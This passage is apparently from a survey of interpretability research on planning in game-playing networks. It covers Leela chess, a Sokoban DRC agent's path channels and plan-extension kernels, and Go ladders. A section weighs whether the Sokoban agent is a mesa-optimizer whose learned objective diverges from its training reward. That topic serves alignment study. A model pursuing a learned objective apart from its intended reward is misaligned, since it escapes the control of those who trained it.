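An inspector could try to predict Leela's moves from the line that the relay in L12H12 carries. This would work on the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues selected, where the line agrees with the move Leela plays. On forgotten puzzles, the relay carries the same kind of information, but Leela plays a different move. The inspector would have read the line correctly but would still need to know what the last layers do with it. The relay therefore also falls short on completeness in this respect, and editing the line might not change Leela's move to match.

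A wrong move also doesn't show that the network failed to find the right one. It is uncertain how widely this applies, because the team found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks of different sizes but ran its causal experiments only on this one.

The inspector also couldn't simply trust the earlier layers. The logit lens gives a move for each layer, and without the solution there is no obvious way to tell which is right. Using layer 13's move instead of Leela's output would solve about 3,800 of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles but fail about 5,500 of the 23,601 that Leela already solves.

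## The Sokoban agent and the plans that probes read from it

Leela chooses each chess move in a single forward pass. An agent with memory could instead draft a plan, improve it over several moves and then follow it, and researchers could watch the plan change. The best-studied agent of this kind plays Sokoban.

### Boxes that can only be pushed

In Sokoban, the agent moves around a small walled board and has to get four boxes onto four targets. It pushes a box by walking into it and can never pull one, so a box in a corner stays there. If that corner is not a target, the level can no longer be solved. Other mistakes are harder to foresee. For example, a box pushed into a corridor may block the only way to another box. Such levels favour an agent that works out the consequences of a push before making it.

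Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained agents on 900,000 randomly generated levels. The boards are 10 by 10 squares, or 8 by 8 without the outer wall. The agent earns 10 for finishing a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target, and it loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step. The team also made harder sets of levels, "medium" ones that a weaker trained agent failed ten times and "hard" ones that a stronger agent failed ten times.

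### Three layers, run three times per move

The network is a DRC, short for "deep repeated ConvLSTM". A ConvLSTM is a convolutional layer with a memory. For each square of the board, it stores a list of 32 numbers called the cell state, one for each channel, and updates each number c by the rule

new c = f × old c + i × u.

Here u is new content that the layer computes from the board and from activations at the square and its neighbours. The layer also computes two "gates" between 0 and 1, where f is the fraction of the old value to keep and i is the fraction of u to add. If the old value is 2.0, u is 0.8, f is 0.9 and i is 0.5, the new value is 1.8 + 0.4 = 2.2.

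Most later work examines DRC(3,3), which has three of these layers and runs them in order three times before every move. Each pass through the three layers is called a tick. The third layer's output feeds back into the first at the next tick, and the cell states carry over from one move to the next. Because each layer processes only 3×3 patches, a signal can cross at most nine squares per move, except through a step that sends each channel's average and maximum to the whole board. The network may therefore need several moves to compute a route that winds around walls.

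Training was model-free, meaning the network learned from rewards alone and was given neither the rules of the game nor a simulator to try moves in. Some earlier agents had a tree search or a forward simulation built into their architecture, but this one had only general-purpose parts.

### What the agent does with extra time

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour alone. An agent that plans should handle unfamiliar levels, learn from relatively few examples and do better with more time to compute. DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels from the ordinary set. When it was trained on levels with four boxes and tested on levels with seven, its success rate fell by 3.5%, compared with 34% for an earlier agent with built-in forward simulation. With only 10,000 training levels, it did 6.5% worse on new levels than on its training levels, while a smaller version, DRC(1,1), did 33.5% worse.

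To test the effect of thinking time, Guez and colleagues made the trained agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level while its network kept running. On medium levels, the agent's success rate rose by about 5%. A recurrent network without the convolutional layout did not improve. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) and found that six thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, with a slight drop beyond sixteen steps.

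The extra steps help most on levels with long solutions. Taufeeque and colleagues looked at the levels that the agent solves with six thinking steps but fails without them. Without thinking time, the agent puts the first box on its target about four steps too early on those levels, which suggests it commits itself before it has dealt with the other boxes.

We would expect this behaviour from an agent that plans, but it could have another cause. The memory starts out empty, and information takes time to spread across the board. A network that used a few extra steps only to work out which squares it could reach, and then followed rules of thumb, would also improve.

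### Reading a direction from every square

Bush and colleagues looked for the agent's plan in a DRC(3,3) that they had trained for 250 million steps. They guessed that the network would store its plan square by square, and defined two labels for each square of the board. One gives the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. The other gives the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each label can be up, down, left, right or "never". The labels describe future moves, so the team could assign them only after the agent had finished the level.

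They then trained linear probes to predict each label from the cell state. A 1×1 probe receives only the 32 numbers at the square it is predicting and has 160 weights, 32 for each of the five answers. A 3×3 probe also receives the eight neighbouring squares and has 1,440 weights. They trained the probes on data from 3,000 levels and tested them on data from another 1,000.

Most squares have the label "never", so plain accuracy would be misleading. The team instead used macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five answers. The F1 score for "up", for example, combines precision (the share of the probe's "up" predictions that are right) with recall (the share of real "up" squares it finds). If 80% of squares were "never", a probe that always answered "never" would be 80% accurate, but its macro F1 would be about 0.18, because it would score 0.89 on "never" and zero on the other four answers.

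The probes on the agent's cell state did far better than baseline probes trained on the raw board. A 1×1 baseline is easy to beat, though, because its input is a single square, while the activations at that square can carry information from the rest of the board. Widening the probes to include the eight neighbouring squares gives a more informative comparison. This helped the baseline a lot but hardly helped the probes on the cell state, so most of what a linear probe can learn about a square's future is already in the activations at that square. The labels were readable in all three layers, with little difference between them.

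The predictions, drawn on the board as arrows, tend to form connected paths from particular boxes to particular targets. The box arrows contain fewer mistakes than the arrows for the agent's own steps, and the mistakes in the agent's path are mostly in stretches where it walks without pushing a box. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network first works out where the boxes should go and then fills in the agent's movements.

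### How the arrows spread

The team also read the plan at every tick to see how it develops. They made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, and the macro F1 score rose over those ticks. The labels record what the agent eventually does, so the rising score means that the arrows came closer to its later behaviour while the board stayed the same.

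The arrows grow from a box toward a target in some levels, and from a target back toward a box in others. Several paths can grow at once. In one level, the arrows first trace the shortest route for a box, down a corridor to the central target. But the box would then block the corridor, and the agent could neither get behind it to push it along nor reach another box. Over the next few ticks, a longer route that avoids the corridor replaces those arrows.

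Bush and colleagues interpret this as something close to parallel bidirectional search. Searching from both ends can save a lot of work because each side covers only half the distance. With three choices per step and a ten-step solution, a forward search might have to consider 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences, while two five-step searches would consider 2 × 3⁵ = 486. The method also suits a convolutional network, which can extend paths all over the board in one tick.

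These observations are better evidence that the agent plans in parallel and bidirectionally than that it searches. The team designed the levels by hand to make the paths easy to see, and it selected the examples. The examples show the network extending routes and replacing a bad one, which could be plan revision without search. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each plan and did not find one. Whether this agent searches is still disputed.

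The arrows also appear in situations that never occurred in training. In examples from Bush and colleagues, the network forms box routes on a board with no agent, handles extra boxes, and changes its routes when walls appear or vanish partway through a level. The network would be unlikely to do this if it had only memorized solutions.

### Making the agent take the long way

To test whether the agent uses the arrows, Bush and colleagues changed some of them. For example, adding the probe's 32 weights for "up" to the cell state at a square makes the probe read "up" there more strongly. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push one box to a target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. They wrote "never" on squares of the short route and a single arrow at the start of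 the long one.

They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long way. For comparison, they made the same edits with random lists of similar size.

| Layer edited | Long walk, probe weights | Long walk, random weights | Long push, probe weights | Long push, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
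| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits succeed surprisingly often, and their results vary widely between random lists, with standard deviations of more than 30 points for the long walk. Almost any strong disturbance on the short route may sometimes drive the agent off it, leaving only the long route. Box pushes in layer 3 give the clearest evidence, because random edits almost never work there.

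The researchers wrote only the first arrow of the long route, and in the examples they show, the network filled in the rest. An edit counted as a success only if the agent also finished the level, so its other skills survived the successful edits. This result comes closer to separability in the narrow sense than the experiments on future moves in the chess network. But the levels were simple. In the pushing levels, the other three boxes started right beside their targets.

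Bush and colleagues also tracked when the arrows appear in training. They saved a copy of the network after every million steps for the first 50 million, then measured how well probes could read the two labels and how many more medium levels the agent solved when given five thinking steps. The two measures rise together, and the agent reliably benefits from thinking time only once the arrows in the last layer are well formed. Many abilities improve during the first 50 million steps, though, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the edits. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar timing in their own agent, which gained most of its benefit from thinking time within 70 million steps.

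### Fifty steps ahead on hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues ran similar tests on the hard levels. They define a plan as *causally represented* if a simple model can extract it from the activations and changing the activations changes the agent's actions to match. Their probes read the output and cell state of all three layers, a total of 192 numbers per square. The box probe has an F1 score of 86.4% and predicts more than 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happen. The probe for the agent's own steps has an F1 score of 72.3%.

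Their edits are more controlled than simply adding the probe's weights. If h is the list of activations at a square and p the probe's list of weights for the desired direction, they change h by the smallest amount that raises the probe's score h · p to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h · p) / (p · p)

If there are only two activations, with h = (1, 0.5), p = (3, 4) and α = 30, the score is 3 + 2 = 5. Since p · p is 25, the edit adds (30 − 5)/25 = 1 copy of p. The result is (4, 4.5), whose score is 12 + 18 = 30. If the score is already above 30, the edit does nothing. The researchers also set the scores for the other directions to zero.

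Edits to the box arrows changed the direction of the push as intended in 49.3% of cases, but edits to the agent's arrows worked in only 7.1%. In the long-walk levels, edits to the agent's arrows succeeded more than 90% of the time. The levels probably explain most of the difference. In the long-walk levels, the only real choice was which path to walk. On a hard level, the agent's steps mostly follow from where the boxes have to go, so changing a step to contradict the box plan has little effect. The edits also differed. Bush and colleagues changed several squares along the short path, while Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the current one.

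The box edits fail about half the time, and Taufeeque and colleagues attribute many of the failures to pushes that would obviously ruin the level, such as pushing a box against a wall that it later has to leave. They also report a "best-case" figure of 82.5%, which counts a position as a success if any of the three alternative directions works without an obvious deadlock. That figure does not establish their explanation, because three independent attempts, each with a 49.3% chance, would succeed at least once in about 87% of positions.

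When the researchers stop editing, the agent usually forms a better plan and follows it. They suggest this happens because the activations on other squares still conflict with the edited one. Changing this agent's plan permanently would require rewriting much more of it than a single arrow.

### Walking in circles to gain time

The agent sometimes walks in a small loop and returns to where it started without touching a box, which Taufeeque and colleagues call pacing. Each step carries a penalty of 0.1 in their version of the game, so pacing lowers the agent's total reward unless the extra time is useful. They found 13,702 of these loops on medium levels. Most begin within the first five steps, when the plan is least developed.

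The F1 score of the box probe rises by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and by 0.60 during other steps at the same stage of a level, so the plan improves 60% faster while the agent paces. The plan also grows by 2.03 squares per step instead of 1.37. Part of this difference may arise because the plan has more room to improve during cycles, since the F1 score is about 51% when a cycle begins and 68% at the comparison steps.

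The experiments that replace pacing with standing still avoid this problem. Six thinking steps at the start remove about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the same number of steps just as it was about to begin a cycle, it followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps in 60% or more of levels. The walking itself therefore contributes little, and the network mainly needs the additional ticks.

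Taufeeque and colleagues also trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more often the agents did so instead of pacing, while the total number of wasted steps stayed about the same. They conclude that most pacing is deliberate. That word may be too strong, because an agent that idled whenever it had no clear plan would also idle in the way that carried the smallest penalty. A safer conclusion is that training favoured the delay because the plan improves in the meantime.

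### Larger boards and smaller networks

The DRC's recurrent layers apply the same weights at every square, so they can run on boards of any size. The last stage flattens the 10×10 board into one long list, which limits the complete network to that size. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced this stage with probes that predict the agent's next action at each square, and learned how to combine the predictions into one move. On medium levels, this move matched the original last stage's choice 77.9% of the time.

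Without further training of the recurrent layers, this version solved 64 of 484 levels larger than 10 squares in both dimensions and 38 of 203 larger in only one. The largest had three to four times the area and number of boxes of the training levels. It solved only 221 of 486 levels within the original limits, so size alone does not explain the low rates on large boards. On simple zigzag courses, it succeeded on every board up to 15×15 and failed from 16×16 upward, however much computing time it had. The process that lays out the arrows therefore works well beyond its training conditions, but only up to a limit.

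The experiment also narrows down where the planning happens. The network's last stage connects 3,200 numbers to 256 units, which takes 819,200 of its 1.29 million weights, or nearly two thirds. Simple probes can roughly do this stage's job, so most of the planning must happen in the three recurrent layers, which hold most of the remaining weights. This division is useful, but the recurrent layers together are not a small component.

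Smaller and simpler networks share some of these properties. In DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one tick per move, a probe can read box arrows that improve with thinking time. The probe has an F1 score of 72.3% on medium levels and does worse on distant moves than on near ones. DRC(1,1) also paces, but thinking steps remove only 60% of its cycles, so more of them may be accidental. Taufeeque and colleagues also tested a ResNet, a deep convolutional network without memory. They report that it causally represents a plan, but they do not report their other main findings for it. It solved 59.4% of medium levels, compared with 76.6% for DRC(3,3). Because it has no memory between moves, it cannot improve a plan from one move to the next, so it gains nothing from standing still or pacing.

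### Places on the board and places in the network

The success of the 1×1 probes shows that the plan is spread across the whole board. Each square holds its own part, so a route across ten squares is stored as ten arrows, one per square, while the other squares hold "never". Three layers, each with 64 squares and 32 channels, contain 6,144 cell-state activations, and every one is at a square the probe can read.

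A linear probe could read the arrows equally well whether the network stores each direction in one channel or spreads it across many. For example, the network could mark "up" with a value of 1 in a single channel and 0 in the rest, or with about 0.18 in each of the 32 channels. Adding the probe's weights to the cell state would edit either code. With the first code, a person could find the "up" channel and look at it directly, as with channel 55 in the mouse, but with the second, no individual channel would mean much. To distinguish the two, one could keep only the few channels with the largest probe weights and test whether reading and editing still work, or look at the channels one at a time, as the later work on "path channels" does.

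## The same Sokoban agent, its path channels and the weights that extend them

In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the channels of a trained DRC(3,3) one at a time to find out whether the Sokoban agent stores its arrows in individual channels. They found several separate channels for each of the four directions. They also studied the weights that connect those channels, which show how the network builds the plan that the channels store. They later published a revised version of the paper as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

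### A plan that fills most of the memory

Bush and colleagues had read the agent's plan from the cell state, but this team focused on the *hidden state*, the output that each layer computes from its cell state and passes to the next layer and the next tick. When they replaced the cell state left over from the previous move with its average, the agent's solve rate fell by about 21%, whereas the same change to the hidden state left the agent unable to solve any level.

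With 32 channels in each of three layers, the hidden state has 96 channels, which the team labelled by hand.

| Group | Channels | What the activations mark |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares where a box will get a push in one particular direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares that the agent will leave in one particular direction |
| Combined path | 29 | A mixture of two or more directions |
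| Grid next action | 4 | The agent's next step, marked at the agent's square |
| Pooled next action | 4 | The agent's next step, marked on every square |
| Entity | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Unknown |

The box-movement, agent-movement and combined channels are the *path channels*. These 59 channels hold the plan and make up 61% of the hidden state. The cheese-tracking channels make up a far smaller share of the mouse's network.

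Path channels take some preparation to read because many store their map one square out of line with the board, and some mark their direction with negative numbers. A person can't tell which way a box will go from any single combined channel. But the channels are about as readable as features built from them. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the hidden state, and every interpretable feature they found was already present in an individual channel. The autoencoder features scored an average of 5.9 F1 points lower than the channels on predicting the agent's next action.

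To check the labels, the team tried to reconstruct each channel from 17 features, five describing the current board and twelve describing future moves. For box-movement channels, the reconstruction had an average correlation of 0.66 with the real activations, compared with 0.21 when it used only the current-board features, so these channels depend on future moves. But a correlation of 0.66 means the features account for only about 44% of the variation, and the correlation for the combined channels (0.48) is not far above that for the unlabelled ones (0.40). The team treats the correlations as lower bounds because the features are either on or off, while real activations build up gradually and can also represent routes that the network later rejects.

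### Arrows for now and arrows for later

Two boxes may have to cross the same square at different times and in different directions, which a single set of arrows could not represent. The network handles this with short-term channels, which predict box movements over roughly the next 10 steps, and long-term channels, which predict those 10 to 50 steps away. Within these ranges, the channels' area under the ROC curve approaches or exceeds 95%. A value of 95% means that, given a random square where the push will happen and a random one where it will not, the channel scores the first higher 95% of the time.

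Suppose one box will move right from a square in 5 steps and another will move down from the same square in 30. The short-term "right" channel and the long-term "down" channel are both active at that square. While active, the "right" channel holds a gate in the short-term "down" channel nearly closed. After the agent pushes the first box, the new image of the board, acting through the network's weights, erases the "right" activation. The gate then opens, and "down" passes from the long-term channel into the short-term one.

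### Erasing what the channels remember

The team tested where the plan accumulates by removing the memory of one group of channels at a time. They replaced the group's activations with those the network would have computed from the previous image alone, starting with an empty memory. The channels could still contribute to the computation within a step, but nothing could build up in them over several steps.

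Removing the memory of all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, while doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. To compare groups of equal size, the team also removed the memory of random sets of 37 path channels. This reduced the solve rate by 41.3%, about four times the effect of removing the memory of the 37 other channels, so the agent relies more on the memory in its path channels.

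The random sets also provide some evidence that the path channels aren't redundant. They leave 22 path channels intact, but erasing the other 63% does 72% as much damage as erasing them all. If the channels were copies of one another, the remaining 22 should have been able to carry the plan. The network seems to need most of them, and nobody has found a small core that holds the plan.

### Writing new arrows into the channels

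The team tested whether the channels control the agent by editing them at 10,000 points in play and counting how often this could change the agent's action. They compared the results with those of the probes from the 2024 paper.

| What the edit targets | Editing channels | Editing with a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled next action | 99.7% | not tested |
| Grid next action | 98.9% | not tested |
| Box and agent movement together | 88.1% | not tested |
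| Box movement | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% | 20.7% |

These are all best-case figures because they count any alternative direction as a success. For box movement, the channels' advantage over the probe is within the margins of error. The channels do much better for the agent's own steps. The team attributes the remaining failures on those steps to positions where the agent is pushing a box, since the agent-movement channels don't influence its movement there.

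The near-perfect scores for the next-action channels are less impressive than they look, because these channels feed almost directly into the output and editing them is close to choosing the agent's move. The path channels act earlier. A "push down" arrow at a box's square also produces a "step down" arrow one square higher, where the agent must stand to push. The agent-movement channels then fill in a walking route to that square. The grid next-action channels pick out the arrow at the agent's current square, and the pooled ones spread it over the board for the last stage to use. This agrees with what Bush and colleagues suspected, that the network plans the boxes' routes first and the agent's walk afterward.

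### Laying a route from both ends

A route begins with the weights that process the image. This part of the network has only linear steps, so the team could combine them into a single 9×9 grid of weights for each gate of each channel and inspect it. In the box-movement channels, these weights place short segments of arrows leading away from boxes and toward targets.

The recurrent layers then lengthen the segments. A *kernel* is the 3×3 grid of weights that determines how one channel's values at a square and its eight neighbours affect another channel at that square. Some kernels copy an arrow one square forward, in the direction it points, and others copy it one square backward. The team calls both kinds *plan extension kernels*.

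Suppose a box is on square 1 of a corridor and the target is on square 5, so the agent has to push right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. In the simplest case, the image weights write "right" on square 1, because the box is there, and on square 4, because the target is next to it. One extension step copies "right" forward from square 1 to square 2 and backward from square 4 to square 3, which completes the route. Extending from the box alone would take three steps.

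| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both ends, at the start | right | | | right |
| Both ends, after one step | right | right | right | right |
| Box only, at the start | right | | | |
| Box only, after one step | right | right | | |
| Box only, after two steps | right | right | right | |
| Box only, after three steps | right | right | right | right |

Building a straight route of n arrows from one end takes n − 1 steps, while building it from both ends takes (n − 2)/2, rounded up. For ten arrows, that is nine steps compared with four. The network can also extend a route several times per move, because it has copies of the box channels in different layers and each layer can add a square. In a 20×20 level, the arrows reached 7 to 10 squares from the box and from the target within the first four moves.

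Copying in both directions also extends activation past the ends of the route. The network cancels this with negative contributions at targets, walls and squares beside boxes, which come partly from the image weights and partly from the entity channels. Other kernels handle corners by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. Their weights are smaller than those of the straight kernels, so a route usually continues straight until something stops it.

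The team calls these kernels a transition model, meaning a representation of how each action changes the board. The name fits because the weights encode where a box goes when the agent pushes it. However, the clean pattern is an average over many kernels, and most of the individual kernels the team displayed, which link one "push down" channel to another, do not show it. Many kernels therefore encode the rule for extending a route together, and a person who inspected only one might not recognize it.

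### Walls that send a negative value back

The network extends routes in a straight line by default, which can lead into a dead end. The extension kernels also help it backtrack. At a wall, the network writes a negative value into the path channel. The kernels that copy arrows along a route also copy this value, which weakens the arrows one after another.

In one 20×20 level, the network extends a route backward from the target to a junction, where it can continue upward or turn. The upward extension is stronger, so the route goes up, turns at a wall and runs into another wall. Negative values then travel back to the junction and weaken the failed branch there until the other branch is stronger. The network extends that branch instead and connects it to the route coming from the box. When the team forced the values at the last wall to be positive, the network drew its route through the wall.

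They repeated the intervention in 512 levels, at moments when an arrow lost more than half its strength in one step after the value at a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making that value positive, at the same size, prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but only 48.9% for short-term channels. They note that negative values in short-term channels also have other functions, such as settling conflicts between directions.

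This is good evidence that the values at obstacles affect the rest of the route. But changing −1 to +1 both removes the negative signal and adds a positive one, which the extension kernels would copy to the neighbouring arrow. The positive signal could preserve that arrow even if something else had been weakening it. Setting the value to zero instead would show how much of the effect comes from the negative signal.

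### Competition between directions

When a box could go either of two ways, the short-term channels compete. At each square, every direction strengthens itself and weakens the others. Suppose that at each tick a direction gains half its own value and loses half its rival's. If "down" starts at 0.50 and "right" at 0.40, they become 0.55 and 0.35, then 0.65 and 0.25, then 0.85 and 0.05. The gap doubles each tick, so a small initial lead soon becomes decisive. The team calls this a *winner-takes-all* mechanism. Long-term channels take no part in it, so the network can keep a later plan for a square without suppressing the current one.

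To test the mechanism, the researchers built a level with two equally good routes for one box: down then right, or right then down. At first both routes were active with nearly equal strength. Within two moves, only the "down" route was still active, because it reinforced itself slightly more. When the researchers set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

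This experiment comes closer to showing a comparison between alternatives than any experiment on the chess network. In Cruz's test, the two lines of play may not have interacted. Here, the competition takes place inside the network and stops when the researchers cut the connections. However, the experiment used only one hand-built level, and it did not measure how often such competition decides a route in ordinary play.

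The team also traced the mechanism through training with the index

(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|),

where "self" is the average weight from a direction's channels to themselves and "cross" is the average weight between different directions. The index rises from −1 to +1 within the first 19 million of the network's 2 billion training steps. By the end of training, self is about 0.5 and cross about −0.2, which gives 0.7/0.7 = 1. But weights of 0.005 and −0.002 would also give 1. The index therefore dates the moment when the weights acquired the right signs, and the competition may have become strong enough to matter only later, since the weights kept growing.

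### Stronger weights for a 40×40 board

If extension kernels build the routes, their strength should limit how far a route can reach. On boards much larger than those in training, the arrows fade after 10 to 15 squares. The agent solves the 20×20 version of the level with the dead end but fails on the 30×30 and 40×40 versions.

The team multiplied the weights that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2, without retraining. The agent then solved the 40×40 version and winding corridors up to 25×25. Before the change, it had failed on winding corridors of 16×16 and larger. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on the 40×40 board got stuck in a loop, and activations elsewhere changed chaotically.

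A simple model shows why only a narrow range of scaling factors works. If each extension passes on 80% of an arrow's strength, about 1% remains after 20 squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the share to 96%, which leaves 44% after 20 squares. A factor of 1.4 raises it to 112%, so the signal grows with distance, and old or mistaken arrows no longer fade. The real network bounds its activations, but they can still stay high when a route should disappear.

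The successful change was predicted from the mechanism. Someone who knew only that a probe could read the plan would have had no reason to try it. The result is less encouraging for editing the planner alone, because the factor was applied to all the recurrent kernels, including those of the non-path channels. Scaling only the path channels' kernels worked less well, as did scaling every weight in the network.

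### Four more training runs

A single network might have learned an unusual solution, so the team trained four others from different random starting weights. They labelled the channels automatically by testing how well each one predicts future moves. In the original network, this method finds all the pooled next-action channels and three of the four grid ones. Its F1 score against the hand labels is 73.7% for box and agent channels.

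The four new networks have 21 to 28 box-movement channels, compared with 31 in the original when counted the same way, and two to five long-term channels. All four show the forward and backward extension patterns in their averaged kernels, and most show clear competition between directions. The solution therefore seems stable for this architecture and this game. But the team compared only the labels and weights in these runs and did not repeat the ablations or edits. Whether a transformer, or a network trained on another game, would learn the same method remains open.

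### Searching for a route and searching for a plan

The team's papers differ on whether all this amounts to search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search, although their definition of search allows the competing plans to be partial.

Part of the researchers' evidence was that they could not find a value for each plan. They trained probes to predict the output of the network's critic, which estimates future reward for use in training. A probe on the whole board explained at least 97.7% of the variation in the critic's estimate. Probes on single squares explained 41.0% to 79.2%, and their readings did not seem to correspond to the values of different plans. The researchers suspected that the whole-board probe was just counting the squares the agent would step on, a number that nearly determines the remaining reward.

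The researchers also did not find two plans present at the same time. In one level, the arrows for a box first led down and to the right and later led elsewhere, as they would if the agent had revised its plan. The researchers also compared the agent with A*, a standard search program that examines positions in order of the steps taken so far plus an estimate of the steps remaining. The agent does not reliably need more thinking time on levels where A* must examine many positions. This result is weak evidence, because a network that extends routes all over the board at once would not need time in proportion to the number of positions. The researchers acknowledged that the agent might search with a different heuristic.

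The later experiments resolve much of this. In the level with two equal routes, the agent represents both candidates at once, and a mechanism chooses between them. The experiments also suggest why the value probes found nothing. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the strength of the arrows serves as the value, so a probe trained to predict the critic's estimate would have had the wrong target.

In another test, they built a level with a 13-square route on the left and a 7-square route on the right, and started the network with all but the last two squares of each route drawn. Both routes reached the target, but the longer one arrived with stronger arrows and suppressed the shorter. When the longer route had three squares left to fill and the shorter had two, the shorter won. The ranking therefore depends mainly on which route connects first, and the network usually prefers short routes because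 they take fewer extensions to complete.

Such a race can still be a search. Breadth-first search also extends all routes at the same speed and keeps the first to arrive, without comparing their lengths. For a single box, the network generates candidate routes, weakens those that hit walls and selects one by its strength. Judging from these few levels, that meets the 2024 definition, though the plans are partial and the evaluation is crude.

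Sokoban is difficult mainly because the boxes interfere with one another, and the case that the network uses search to handle this interference is much weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues report that the network has no unified representation of the board's future state and considers each box separately. They cannot explain how it decides to switch from one box to another and then return to the first. The 2024 paper describes a level where the agent endlessly tries to put two boxes on the same target. A program that compared plans for the whole level would reject any plan that sent two boxes to one target. So the network may search for routes without searching over complete solutions. If so, the 2024 paper's cautious conclusion and much of the later account could both be right.

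### An objective of its own

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the agent is a mesa-optimizer because it has a learned value function as well as a planning process. They call it agentic, in contrast to transformers that appear to perform a kind of linear regression internally. In conference slides, they say more cautiously that the agent has "sort of a value function".

Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer requires both a search and an explicitly represented objective. The agent's search for box routes partly meets this definition, but the objective is harder to find. The network marks the targets, and routes that reach them tend to survive, but nobody has identified a part that takes a finished plan and returns a score. An arrow's strength means both "push this way" and "this route is promising", and it changes as neighbouring arrows strengthen or weaken it. The critic produces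 an explicit score that closely follows the reward, but this is a separate output that the network does not use to choose the next move.

The team points out that the learned value differs from the training reward, because the reward subtracts 0.1 for each step and the arrows do not encode a route's length. They consider the difference benign. In the test with two routes, choosing the longer one would add six pushes and lower the reward by 0.6. But the mismatch shows how hard it is to separate the objective from the search. The preference for short routes comes from how fast the kernels extend them, so it is part of the procedure rather than any stored goal, and someone who looked only for a goal would miss it.

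The label also depends on how much one expects of an optimizer. In *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a researcher at FAR AI, which also produced the Sokoban work, describes a network that solves mazes by eliminating every branch that leads nowhere. The researcher calls it "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but considers its range of goals too narrow to reveal much about more capable systems. The Sokoban agent also orders its pushes and stores plans for later, but it too has only one kind of goal.

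FAR AI had already called the Sokoban agent a mesa-optimizer in *Pacing Outside the Box*, a forum post that cites the agent's improvement with extra thinking time. Behaviour alone cannot establish that claim. The later work on the weights is much better evidence because it examines the agent's internal procedure, but it supports the claim that the network searches for routes more firmly than the claim that it optimizes an objective it represents.

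### Different roles in the same weights

In this network, the entity channels mostly record where the targets are, the path channels hold the plan, and the kernels between them encode where a push leads. In the experiments, changing an arrow redirects the agent, putting a positive value at a wall prevents pruning, and cutting the links between two directions leaves both routes in place.

However, these roles don't have separate components. The kernels that extend a route also carry the negative values that prune it, so deleting them would stop both. This may be why the team blocked the pruning by changing activations at the walls. Turning a corner and suppressing a competing direction both use connections between the channels of different directions, so cutting those connections to stop the suppression may also impair turning. The same three layers perform all these roles and keep their results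 in one recurrent state.

Changing the agent's goal would be harder still. An experimenter could write a false target into the entity channels to make the agent deliver a box to an ordinary square, but every layer also receives the processed image at every tick, so the image weights would keep starting routes from the real targets. The team's notes record that ablating one entity channel changed the agent's behaviour in 18 of 20 levels, but they do not describe what the agent did instead. The published experiments do not include an attempt to give the agent a new target.

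Some influences on the plan remain unidentified. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can switch the network to a different route for no apparent reason. The 21 unlabelled channels may contribute to such choices, and the team says the network seems to use them more on difficult levels. The team is confident that these channels affect the agent's actions only through the short-term path channels, because several short-term path channels predict the next action with more than 99% accuracy by the ROC measure. Accurate prediction does not prove this, since a channel can match the agent's choice without being its only cause. If the team is right, someone reading the path channels would see which route the network had chosen but not what caused the choice.

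## Ladders in Go, paths in trees and rhymes in verse

The Sokoban network keeps its plan on a grid that matches the game board, so researchers knew roughly where to look for it, but a transformer that reads text has no such grid. A Go network, which still has a board, falls between the two, as does a small transformer that receives a tree as a plain list of its branches.

### A stone on the far side of the board

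In a ladder in Go, the attacker repeatedly threatens to capture some stones, and the defender adds a stone each time to escape. The stones form a staircase across the board until they reach the edge, where the attacker captures them all. If one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, already stands in the way, the defender gains a turn and escapes. A person can judge a ladder by imagining it move by move, so ladders are a natural place to search for look-ahead in a network.

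*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Haoxing Du, 2023) examines how Leela Zero judges ladders. Leela Zero is a Go network, separate from the similarly named chess network. It was trained to predict the results of a tree search, and Du wanted to know whether it had learned to search internally. It has 40 layers of 256 channels, and each channel is a 19×19 grid.

Du made 50 pairs of boards, each with the same ladder, and placed a breaker on one board of each pair. The network gives the move that continues the ladder a probability of about 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. Du then copied activations from the board with the breaker into a run on the board without it, and measured how much of the drop this reproduced:

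effect = (patched − no breaker) / (breaker − no breaker)

Each term is an average log probability. The value is −0.925 without a breaker and −3.375 with one, so a patch that lowers it to −2.15 has an effect of 50%.

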